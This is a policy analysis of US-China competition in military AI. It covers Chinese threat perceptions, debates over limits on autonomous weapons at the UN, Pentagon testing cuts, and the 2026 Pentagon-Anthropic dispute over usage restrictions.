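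Fedasiuk reports that the authors sometimes relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and forces. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng 2025) quotes a passage that shows how this could happen. In 2020 two Chinese authors wrote that the US military had proposed its "Third Offset" strategy in 2016 and released a national AI research plan and a roadmap for unmanned systems covering 2009 to 2034. The Third Offset, an effort to keep America's military advantage through new technology, dates from 2014. The White House, not the military, published the research plan. The roadmap was about 11 years old, and the Pentagon had replaced it several times. A reader could easily have mistaken old American plans for a description of American forces in 2020.

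The comparison with the missile gap is only partly right. Americans in 1960 feared a Soviet lead when the United States was ahead, whereas the Chinese analysts exaggerated the strength of a rival that probably did lead.

Fedasiuk also uses the articles to challenge the idea that the American military lags behind the PLA in adopting AI. But authors who overestimate American AI are unreliable sources on whether the United States is ahead. Their complaints about the PLA's shortages of data, trained people and advanced chips are better evidence, because they were in a better position to know about those.

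His finding applies to the late 2010s. Since then, American officers have used AI to choose targets in Iran, and the best American models can now carry out most of a simulated attack on a company network. Some claims that were exaggerated in 2018 would fairly describe American AI in 2026.

### Why Chinese authors watch the United States

Zeng read 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 whose titles contained the words for "intelligent" and "military." Ninety of them mentioned the United States, and they named it more often than all other countries combined. The earliest article, from 1988, described American software for military decisions and urged China to "have some sense of urgency." Few other articles on the subject appeared until 2015.

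Interest then rose quickly, partly because of the Third Offset and partly because of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. AlphaGo was a civilian project, but the most cited of the 140 articles was about its military potential. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defense University, who co-wrote that article, warned elsewhere that if China could not catch up in military AI, "we may never catch up." Dunford and his colleagues later gave Americans much the same warning.

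In 2022, Li Hao and Du Yanbo criticized colleagues who overestimated AI and warned that adopting it could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder." Zeng found few such doubts, though the search terms may have favored enthusiasts.

### Is the belief in American superiority still exaggerated?

Most of the authors in Bresnick's collection from 2020 to 2022 thought the United States was ahead. Writers at Tsinghua University, one of China's best, went further, saying that Chinese military intelligentization was "still in its infancy" compared with other military powers. Bresnick thinks this may overstate China's weakness. In *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview, he added that some authors believed the gap was growing.

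In 2017 Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, warned that China had to avoid a "huge generation gap" with its rivals. More recent writers sound more confident. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), quotes a professor at a PLA university who wrote in 2025 that AI could help China create a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries. The professor was expressing a hope rather than assessing the PLA. Yuan (2026), drawing on Chinese military and academic writing, judges that China is narrowing the gap rapidly but has not overtaken the United States.

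The war in Iran gave Chinese writers much better evidence of American strength than old roadmaps had. In April 2026 a *PLA Daily* commentary called it the first war in which AI was part of the entire cycle of operations, from analyzing intelligence to assessing results. According to Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, the commentary said the campaign had "validated" AI's value and urged the PLA to adopt it faster. The published figures are not enough to validate it, because they cover the campaign's speed but not its errors.

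Chinese writers have less reason to exaggerate the American advantage in chips, because American export controls work only if China still needs American technology. Even before the broad controls of October 2022, a sensor industry leader who wanted state support wrote that it would be "impossible" for Chinese companies to get the most advanced foreign technology. Chinese companies did depend on foreign technology, but his prediction was too sweeping, since some restricted technology still reaches China.

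Chinese beliefs about AI and nuclear weapons remain the hardest to check. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts fear AI will help the United States find China's nuclear forces on land and at sea, destroy many of them and shoot down what remains. Overestimating this ability could lead China to build many more launchers than it needs. Suppose that China has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and that American defenses could stop ten warheads. Ten warheads would get through if American forces could destroy 80 launchers before they fired, but none would if AI let them destroy 90. Chinese planners who believed the United States could destroy 90 percent of their launchers would think they needed 200 to get ten warheads through. American analysts who saw China double its launchers might conclude that it wanted to be able to strike first.

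Public evidence does not show that American AI can find mobile launchers this reliably. But Chinese planners cannot rule it out, and the consequences of being wrong would be enormous.

### How two rivals can frighten each other

Mutual threat inflation occurs when two rivals each exaggerate the other's capability. It can become a loop in which American officials cite a Chinese plan to justify a new program, Chinese writers cite that program to justify one of their own, and Americans then cite the Chinese response. The table gives four statements that fit this pattern.

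| Date | Who | What they pointed to | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Chuck Hagel, US defense secretary | Chinese and Russian military modernization | The Third Offset |
| 2017 | Wang Li | The Third Offset and American AI research plans | More Chinese research on military AI |
| 2021 | Eric Schmidt's national commission | China's AI ambitions and progress | American forces "AI-ready" by 2025 |
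| 2026 | *PLA Daily* | American use of AI against Iran | Faster adoption of AI by the PLA |

The clearest example of each side reacting to the other is the Third Offset, a program the Pentagon announced to stay ahead of China and Russia. Wang Li, an employee of a Chinese defense company, cited it in an article as proof that China "urgently needs to catch up."

There is much less evidence on whether such citations led to funding. Fedasiuk found that Chinese experts often used the gap with the United States to argue for more research and investment, but this doesn't show why officials approved any particular program. China's national AI plan of July 2017 came less than a year after two White House reports on AI, and Zeng believes that Chinese officials imitated the American approach. But China had AI programs before 2016, most of the 2017 plan was about the civilian economy, and a government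 can copy another country's good idea without fearing that country.

The statements in the table also do not show that both sides were inflating the threat. Hagel was right that China was modernizing its forces, and Wang was right that the Pentagon wanted to widen its lead. Zeng describes the contest as a security dilemma, which can continue even if neither side exaggerates.

Spending estimates provide better evidence of exaggeration. Bresnick recalled that a figure of $100 billion a year for all Chinese AI spending had circulated in Washington without a source, whereas CSET's research put the amount closer to $10 billion. Fedasiuk found that, in roughly the same period, Chinese authors were using inaccurate projections of American investment. Nobody has shown that the inaccurate figures on either side decided a budget.

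Zeng thinks American fears of losing encouraged the Biden administration to restrict chip exports to China. Those restrictions had other causes too, including the PLA's real interest in American chips. Fedasiuk advised against arms racing, but in the same study he recommended limiting the PLA's access to advanced chips. These recommendations are hard to combine, because Chinese officials could easily see the limits as part of a race.

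### How much do the authors matter?

Academics do not set Chinese policy, and Bresnick said it was "completely unclear" how much influence the ones he studied had. Most of them published in journals run by the PLA, its universities or state-owned companies, so people in the defense establishment probably read them. But that does not show that Xi Jinping or his generals share their views.

Some authors also stood to gain from describing a strong rival. Wang Li, for example, works for a major supplier of AI to the PLA. Some of the authors Zeng read placed China behind Russia and Israel in the practical use of AI, which suggests that describing China as backward had become a habit. Both the incentive and the habit make the articles weaker evidence of what their authors believed. Their sincerity matters less for the loop, because an insincere warning can still persuade the official who approves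 the money, and Americans who later see the new program cannot tell whether the fear behind it was sincere.

Secrecy is the strongest reason to doubt that Chinese authors overestimated the United States. Fedasiuk compared their claims with public information, and *The Kitchen Sync*, a 2020 newsletter from The Dispatch, objected that both countries were certainly developing secret AI weapons to use by surprise. Some Chinese claims that looked exaggerated in 2020 may have been more accurate than outsiders knew. But secret programs would not excuse an author for citing an obsolete public roadmap.

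### What Chinese authors fear about escalation

The Chinese analysts Fedasiuk cites believed that AI would make strategic stability worse, most often because it could cause miscalculation or weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Most of the analysts Bresnick cites also worried about stability. Some feared that cyberattacks would happen too quickly for leaders to control, or that autonomous weapons would attack nuclear command systems. In an op-ed summarized by CSET, Bresnick wrote that many Chinese experts feared "rapid, uncontrollable" escalation, possibly to nuclear war. The Jamestown Foundation describes a *PLA Daily* op-ed about drone swarms that could get through several layers of air defense and strike nuclear forces first.

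Another fear, Yuan explains, is that neither side will understand how the other's AI reaches its decisions. Neither could then predict what that AI would do in a crisis, and a false alarm could look like preparation for an attack. Yuan also reports the view that American military AI will drive an arms race, but the footnote contains only the words "Chinese sources here," so readers can't tell whose view it is.

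By contrast, Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or uncontrolled AI in more than 100 articles and news reports from January 2024 to July 2025, though the articles did discuss poor data and hacking. Chinese concern may have faded as the technology improved, or censorship may have tightened, but a simpler explanation is that the studies covered different kinds of writing. Bresnick's collection included work by civilian academics and articles specifically about strategic stability, while many of the later articles were about finding and striking targets or moving supplies. An engineer writing about data links has little reason to discuss nuclear war. Chinese foreign policy journals were still publishing on AI and strategic stability in 2025, including a long article on the effects of American military AI.

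### What this means for talks

If the concern is mainly among foreign policy specialists, American negotiators could find their Chinese counterparts well informed about escalation while the officers buying AI systems give it little thought. Talks would then need to include those officers. Wang and colleagues suggest raising the neglected risks in official talks or in meetings between nongovernment experts.

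Chinese officials may also be reluctant to accept limits because they believe they are behind. Bresnick mentioned reports that China did not take AI risks very seriously in its talks with the United States. He found them believable because Chinese leaders might not want to restrict a technology they hoped would help them catch up. He thought binding agreements would be difficult and recommended first seeking a shared understanding of the risks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi took a small step of this kind by agreeing that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

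Fedasiuk wanted talks about autonomous weapons and AI to remain separate from efforts to limit China's nuclear arsenal. This could keep a dispute over warhead numbers from blocking progress on AI. But complete separation would be hard, because some Chinese experts fear that American AI could threaten that arsenal.

Reassurance is difficult for the same reason. An American official would have good reason to say that AI could not find China's mobile launchers even if that were false. Promises about a country's own nuclear systems may be easier to exchange. Yuan lists the degree of human control and the danger of depending on a single AI system among the main influences on whether nuclear weapons are used. Each government could keep people in charge and maintain a backup without waiting for the other, and would reveal few secrets by describing these measures.

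## How is competition with China used against limits on autonomous weapons?

In March 2021 Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI advised the US government to oppose a global ban on autonomous weapons. One reason it gave was that "commitments from states such as Russia or China likely would be empty ones." No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, although the ordinary laws of war apply to them. The main American rule is a Defense Department directive, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

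### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under its human-control requirement, designers must build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

The directive does not say how much judgment is appropriate, and it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could send a drone to search an area for enemy radars and let it strike any it found. The human judgment would then be the commander's choice of weapon, area and time.

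Most of the directive is about review and testing:

1. Before formal development begins, three senior officials must approve the weapon. They include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must also stay within the time and area its commander set, or else stop or ask for instructions.
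3. Senior officials must approve it again before units receive it.

Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected do not need this senior approval. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, when a person may be too slow to respond. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive slows the adoption of autonomous weapons and makes someone accountable for them, but it does not ban them.

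The 2023 text was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cited it. The Pentagon can change the directive without permission but must report any change to Congress within 30 days.

### The argument from Chinese defection

The case against going further usually has this structure:

1. China will build weapons that select and attack targets on their own.
2. China would break a promise to limit them, or nobody could check whether it was keeping one.
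3. The weapons would give a decisive advantage to a country that had them over one that did not.
4. A limit would therefore bind only the United States and leave it at a decisive disadvantage.

Opponents of limits on autonomous weapons cite competition with China to argue that the United States should refuse them. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, made this argument in a 2023 *New York Times* essay, writing that "our adversaries will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology. Karp had a commercial interest in this conclusion because Palantir sells the Maven targeting software.

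Schmidt's commission supported some limits. It wanted the Pentagon to keep its reviews, and it recommended asking Russia and China to promise that only people would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. This seems inconsistent with the view that their promises can't be trusted, but the United States intended to keep people in charge of its own nuclear weapons anyway, so it would lose nothing if the others lied.

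The same reasoning supports keeping much of Directive 3000.09. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries misidentified a British jet and a US Navy jet and shot them down, killing three crew members. Rules that prevent such accidents help American forces whether or not China has similar rules. The argument that China would not observe the same limits applies mainly to limits that would deny American forces something useful in war.

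### What China says it would ban

The PLA's purchasing requests and military writings support the claim that China will build highly autonomous weapons. They do not show that China will remove people from decisions to kill. Most of the PLA authors in CNA's study did not want that, at least for major decisions.

At the United Nations, China has favored a ban in principle for years. In April 2018 its diplomats said they wanted a short agreement against using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not against developing them. Their definition made the offer much smaller than it sounded. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) lists five traits from a 2022 Chinese paper, and China would prohibit only a weapon that had all of them:

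- It is lethal.
- It operates with no possibility of human intervention.
- Nobody can switch it off.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It changes its own behavior in ways that people do not control.

This ban would not cover a drone that chose and killed its own targets if the drone had a working off switch. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons. China could probably comply with the ban without giving up any weapon it wanted, so its compliance would reveal little about whether it would comply with a stricter one.

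For the remaining weapons, China proposes "appropriate" human involvement, which is about as vague as the American standard. It says it will support a binding treaty only "when the conditions are mature," meaning after countries have agreed on definitions. The Lieber Institute's article concludes that this lets China sound humanitarian while protecting the PLA's plans. That seems right, but the United States has protected its freedom of action in much the same way.

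### Could anyone check?

The argument's best-supported premise is that limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but autonomy is mostly software, which the images don't show. The same drone can fly under remote control during an inspection and choose its own targets after a software update. An inspector who read the code would learn military secrets and still could not be sure that the drones would run the same code in a war.

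China is a party to the treaty that requires countries to review whether new weapons are lawful, but it reveals very little about its reviews, according to a Lieber Institute article. The article also describes other major powers as secretive about the autonomous weapons they are building.

Some limits would be easier to check than others. Countries could agree not to put autonomous weapons in certain places, or to keep records of each attack for investigators to examine after an accident. Neither measure would reveal a secret program. A government could also fake its records, but they would have to match the wreckage, radio signals and witness accounts.

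The ease of changing software also weakens the case that cheating would be decisive. If China could make its drones autonomous with an update, the United States could do the same in response, provided it already had suitable drones and tested software. A treaty could allow both. Training crews would still take time, however, and a short war might end first.

### Are the weapons decisive?

In Ukraine, software that steers a drone through jamming on the last stretch of its flight has proved extremely valuable. A pilot has usually chosen the target by then, so a rule requiring humans to select targets would not forbid this software. The rule would be a greater handicap in a war over Taiwan, where jamming could cut drones off from their pilots before they found any ships. The handicap would be greater still in defending against hundreds of incoming missiles, which is why Directive 3000.09 makes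 an exception for such defenses.

The answer matters as much as China's honesty does. Suppose that, for the United States, the best result is for both countries to keep a limit, worth 3 points. If both build the weapons, the result is worth 1. Building them while China keeps the limit is worth 2, and keeping the limit while China builds them is worth 0. If the chance that China keeps the limit is *p*, then:

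- keeping the limit is worth 3*p* on average;
- building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*.

Keeping the limit is better if *p* is more than 50 percent. If the weapons are so decisive that being the only side without them is worth −4 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 83 percent. If they make so little difference that being the only side without them is worth 0.8, it falls to 17 percent. People with the same opinion of China may therefore disagree about a treaty because they disagree about how decisive the weapons are.

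The United States may also value being the only country with the weapons more highly. If that is worth 4 points instead of 2, building is always better by 1 point, even if China is certain to keep its word, so distrust of China is not the real objection. A treaty could still help if each side could detect a violation and respond, because the practical choice would be between both keeping the limit, worth 3, and both building, worth 1.

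### The record of agreements between rivals

Past agreements support neither general trust nor general despair:

| Agreement | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Mainly satellites | The United States detected an illegal Soviet radar, which Soviet leaders later admitted and agreed to dismantle |
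| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Inspections | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | No inspections | No country is known to have fielded such lasers on a large scale |

The best precedent for those who expect China to cheat is the Soviet biological weapons program, which, like autonomy, was easy to hide and had a plausible civilian purpose. The best precedent for those who don't is the ban on blinding lasers. A Chinese company was offering such a laser for sale in 1995, yet China later joined the ban. But autonomous drones may be central to plans for winning a war, which blinding lasers never were.

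Agreements about behavior can be easier to keep than agreements about weapons. Horowitz suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modeled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together. Countries would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning, so that an accident would be less likely to start a fight. Each navy can see how the other's vessels behave, so it would not have to inspect their software. But the agreement would not limit the use of these systems in a war.

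### From General Assembly votes to the 2026 conference

UN talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a treaty. The General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions on the subject are not binding.

On November 6, 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution urging countries to finish drafting the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, so that negotiations could follow. The vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The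 United States had voted for the first such resolution in 2023 but opposed this one. In October 2026, another resolution won 163 votes in the committee, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The table shows how five governments voted in the committee in 2025 and what they have said about a treaty. India's position comes from its formal explanation of its vote, and the others come from statements and reports of UN meetings in 2025 and 2026.

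| Government | Vote in November 2025 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | For, as a sponsor | Countries should begin negotiating binding rules |
| India | For | The CCW is the right forum and should balance military needs with humanitarian ones |
| China | Abstained | A treaty should wait until conditions are "mature" |
| Russia | Against | Existing law is enough, and each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control |
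| United States | Against | Voluntary norms are preferable to an immediate treaty |

A state could vote for the resolution and still oppose a treaty. India (2025) explained its vote by thanking the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. Ten months later, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted Lex International, which funds work on such issues, as naming India among the "key opponents of negotiations," along with the United States, Russia and Israel.

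The CCW's expert group finished a three-year mandate on September 4, 2026, by agreeing on elements for a possible instrument. The group's Dutch chair said these covered a description of the weapons, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged governments in a working paper, ICRC (2026), not to weaken the draft's definition or prohibitions. Austria complained afterward that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes, including the deletion of important paragraphs.

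Even so, support for negotiations was broad. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Automated Decision Research had also recorded 130 states that supported a binding treaty in general. Russia and the United States were among the most active speakers in the group's 2026 sessions.

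The review conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented this. The conference instead gave the experts two more years and left open whether the result would be binding.

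In an interview for *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said that governments had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, not to "negotiate" one, and that they had dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement," but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) also quotes campaigners who called it "watered-down."

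Other countries were bigger obstacles than China in these accounts. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules soon. At the September meeting, China had asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. This does not prove that China wanted a strict treaty, since under the consensus rule it could let Russia and the United States block one and avoid the blame. But the United States helped stop the negotiations that would have forced China to say which limits it would accept.

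Supporters of limits could now write a treaty outside the CCW, as other governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Rauf thinks whether they do depends partly on what the next two years produce. No single country could veto such a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban on cluster munitions. A similar treaty might shame them or restrict their suppliers, but it would not address American worries about China.

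### Voluntary promises

Voluntary rules have also lost support. Both the United States and China endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at a 2023 summit in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document and China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 attending countries signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did.

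An American-led declaration on military AI from 2023 is not binding, though Horowitz says 60 countries have endorsed it. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the declaration's original draft called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

The Biden-Xi statement of November 2024 promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It shows that the two governments can agree on a limit they both already want, but not that either would accept one that required a sacrifice. It also has no means of verification. Shanahan worries most that the statement leaves out AI that shapes what leaders believe. A president could personally order a launch after AI had misread a sensor or an intelligence report. Shanahan also thought it was unclear whether later American administrations would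 build on the statement.

### Human-control bills in Congress

Members of Congress have had more success limiting AI in nuclear weapons than in other weapons. In 2023 a bipartisan group proposed banning federal funding for nuclear launches decided by AI without meaningful human control. The defense act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The argument that China would defect from limits has little force here, because few American officials want AI to launch nuclear weapons even if China allows it.

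In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The bill followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the company's limits on autonomous weapons.

A law would be harder to undo than Directive 3000.09, which a defense secretary could weaken during a crisis or an arms race. The main drawback of this permanence is that the Pentagon might have to wait for Congress to change the law if China fielded weapons that American forces could counter only with autonomous ones. An emergency waiver would reduce the delay, but a broad one would restore much of the discretion the bill was meant to remove.

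How much a bill requiring human authorization would restrict the US military depends partly on what counts as authorization. If an officer must approve every target, the bill could prevent defenses from working against a large missile attack. If an officer only has to switch on the system for a stated area and period, those defenses could still operate, but the military could also carry out many attacks on targets nobody had seen. The bill would bind only the United States, so China's behavior matters mainly for the weapons that the bill's wording would forbid.

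## How is competition with China used against testing and other safety constraints?

A safety constraint is any rule, test, review or contract term that limits how or how fast the military fields an AI system. Laws and treaties on autonomous weapons are one kind. Since 2025 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth have weakened or resisted several others, but they and their officials mentioned China in only some of these cases.

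| Decision or statement | Main reasons given | Did it name China? |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts to the Pentagon's test office, May 2025 | Redundancy, speed and savings | No |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Military AI is a race | No, only "adversaries" |
| Trump's and Hegseth's posts against the AI company Anthropic, February 2026 | Elected leaders, not a company, control the military | No |
| Under Secretary Emil Michael's account of that dispute, March 2026 | The military needs autonomous defenses and a dependable supplier | Yes |
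| Trump on AI guardrails, November 2026 | Guardrails must not leave the country far behind | Yes |

China's absence from the January strategy may reflect a wider change in priorities. That month's National Defense Strategy ranked deterring China below defending the United States and the Western Hemisphere, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), a US Army War College article.

### "Speed wins"

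The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy on January 9. In it Hegseth told senior officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI systems that don't fully do what people intend. He offered no evidence for this comparison. Moving too slowly could easily be the greater danger with software that drafts supply orders and the lesser one with software that helps choose targets, but the strategy covers both.

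Hegseth wanted to shorten or remove several kinds of review:

- Units should get the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- Offices should quickly accept one another's security approvals for software instead of repeating the work.
- Officials who deny the Pentagon's AI office access to data must justify the denial within seven days.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate.

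The board cannot waive tests that Congress requires. That limit does not cover Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which is not a statute, but the strategy does not mention the directive. Hegseth also ordered officials to measure speed, usage and effects on missions, but did not ask them to count errors.

He wrote that the United States had to build on its "lead over our adversaries," and did not claim that it was behind. Officials can therefore use the idea of a race to justify haste whether the country is behind or ahead. If they would choose the same policy under any estimate of China's capabilities, the policy does not depend on the estimate.

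Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago, but that the Pentagon has not built up its ability to evaluate the systems it fields. In May it raised from one to eight the number of companies whose most advanced models could run on its most highly classified networks, but did not increase evaluation staff or equipment to match. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI but did not assign that work to any office or direct money to it. The Pentagon still missed its July deadline for demonstrations, which suggests that waivable rules were not the only thing slowing it down. Kane and Chaudhry add that rushed evaluation can slow adoption, because officers avoid a system if nobody knows how it fails.

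### Cuts to the test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The office oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the fielding of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The order affected the testing of all kinds of weapons, not just those with AI.

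Congress's auditors report in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office had 89 authorized civilian positions before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. Other sources put the starting number between 82 civilians, in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), and 126 positions, in a letter from lawmakers. The number of weapons programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. By the auditors' figures, the office had about three programs per position before the cuts, nearly six just after them and about four by January.

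These averages do not capture the loss of expertise. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee programs in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The reorganization did streamline some processes.

In August 2026 the lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that the Pentagon had still not given them any analysis to justify the cuts. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), also complained that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Without those reports, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether fielding weapons faster is making them worse.

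Hegseth's order did not identify any program that the office had delayed or give the length of any delay, so nobody can tell how much time the cuts saved. The cuts could even slow some programs if the remaining staff take longer to review test plans. Many of the fastest programs had little to do with the office anyway. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a quicker purchasing path called the middle tier.

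### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can also impose constraints. Anthropic's terms of use barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce these limits through the software or see how the military used its models. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk at first, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

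That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI would do for surveillance. In the January strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days.

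On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

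Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and formally designated it a supply chain risk on March 3. He relied on a four-page memo by Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, who had led the talks. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it wanted a role in approving operations and that it had become hostile in the press. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

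The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that Anthropic had no way to change or shut down a model the military had already installed, and that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted a government appeal.

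The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as unwilling to manage the military's AI purchases "during an active military conflict," a reference to the conflict with Iran, not China.

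On September 25 the same court voted two to one to uphold the designation. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

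Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree.

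### Authority, reliability and a Chinese missile

Most of the Pentagon's case would be the same if China had no AI. Unlike the head of a company, a president who misuses the military can be voted out. Commanders also need to know before a battle whether their software will do what they ask.

SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that, on a podcast in March, Michael gave the example of the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said that Anthropic had offered exceptions for this case and for drone swarms, but that he could not predict everything the military might need over the next 20 years. In a court declaration, he added that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time to ask for exceptions, which would be useless with only 90 seconds to respond. Anthropic disputes parts of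 his account.

Michael had a point that exceptions are hard to write in advance. But his example is weak evidence that the limits would have helped China, since by his own account Anthropic was willing to allow the use he described. The Pentagon could also buy from Google, OpenAI and xAI, which had accepted its terms.

The limits do not seem to have slowed the military's most important use of Claude so far. They were still in Anthropic's terms when American officers used the model to help choose targets in Iran. The blacklisting, however, created months of work for the offices that had to remove Claude from their systems. Competition with China can therefore also be an argument against the blacklisting, and ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* discussed how China benefits from it. The limits could matter more in a war over Taiwan, where jamming would be heavy.

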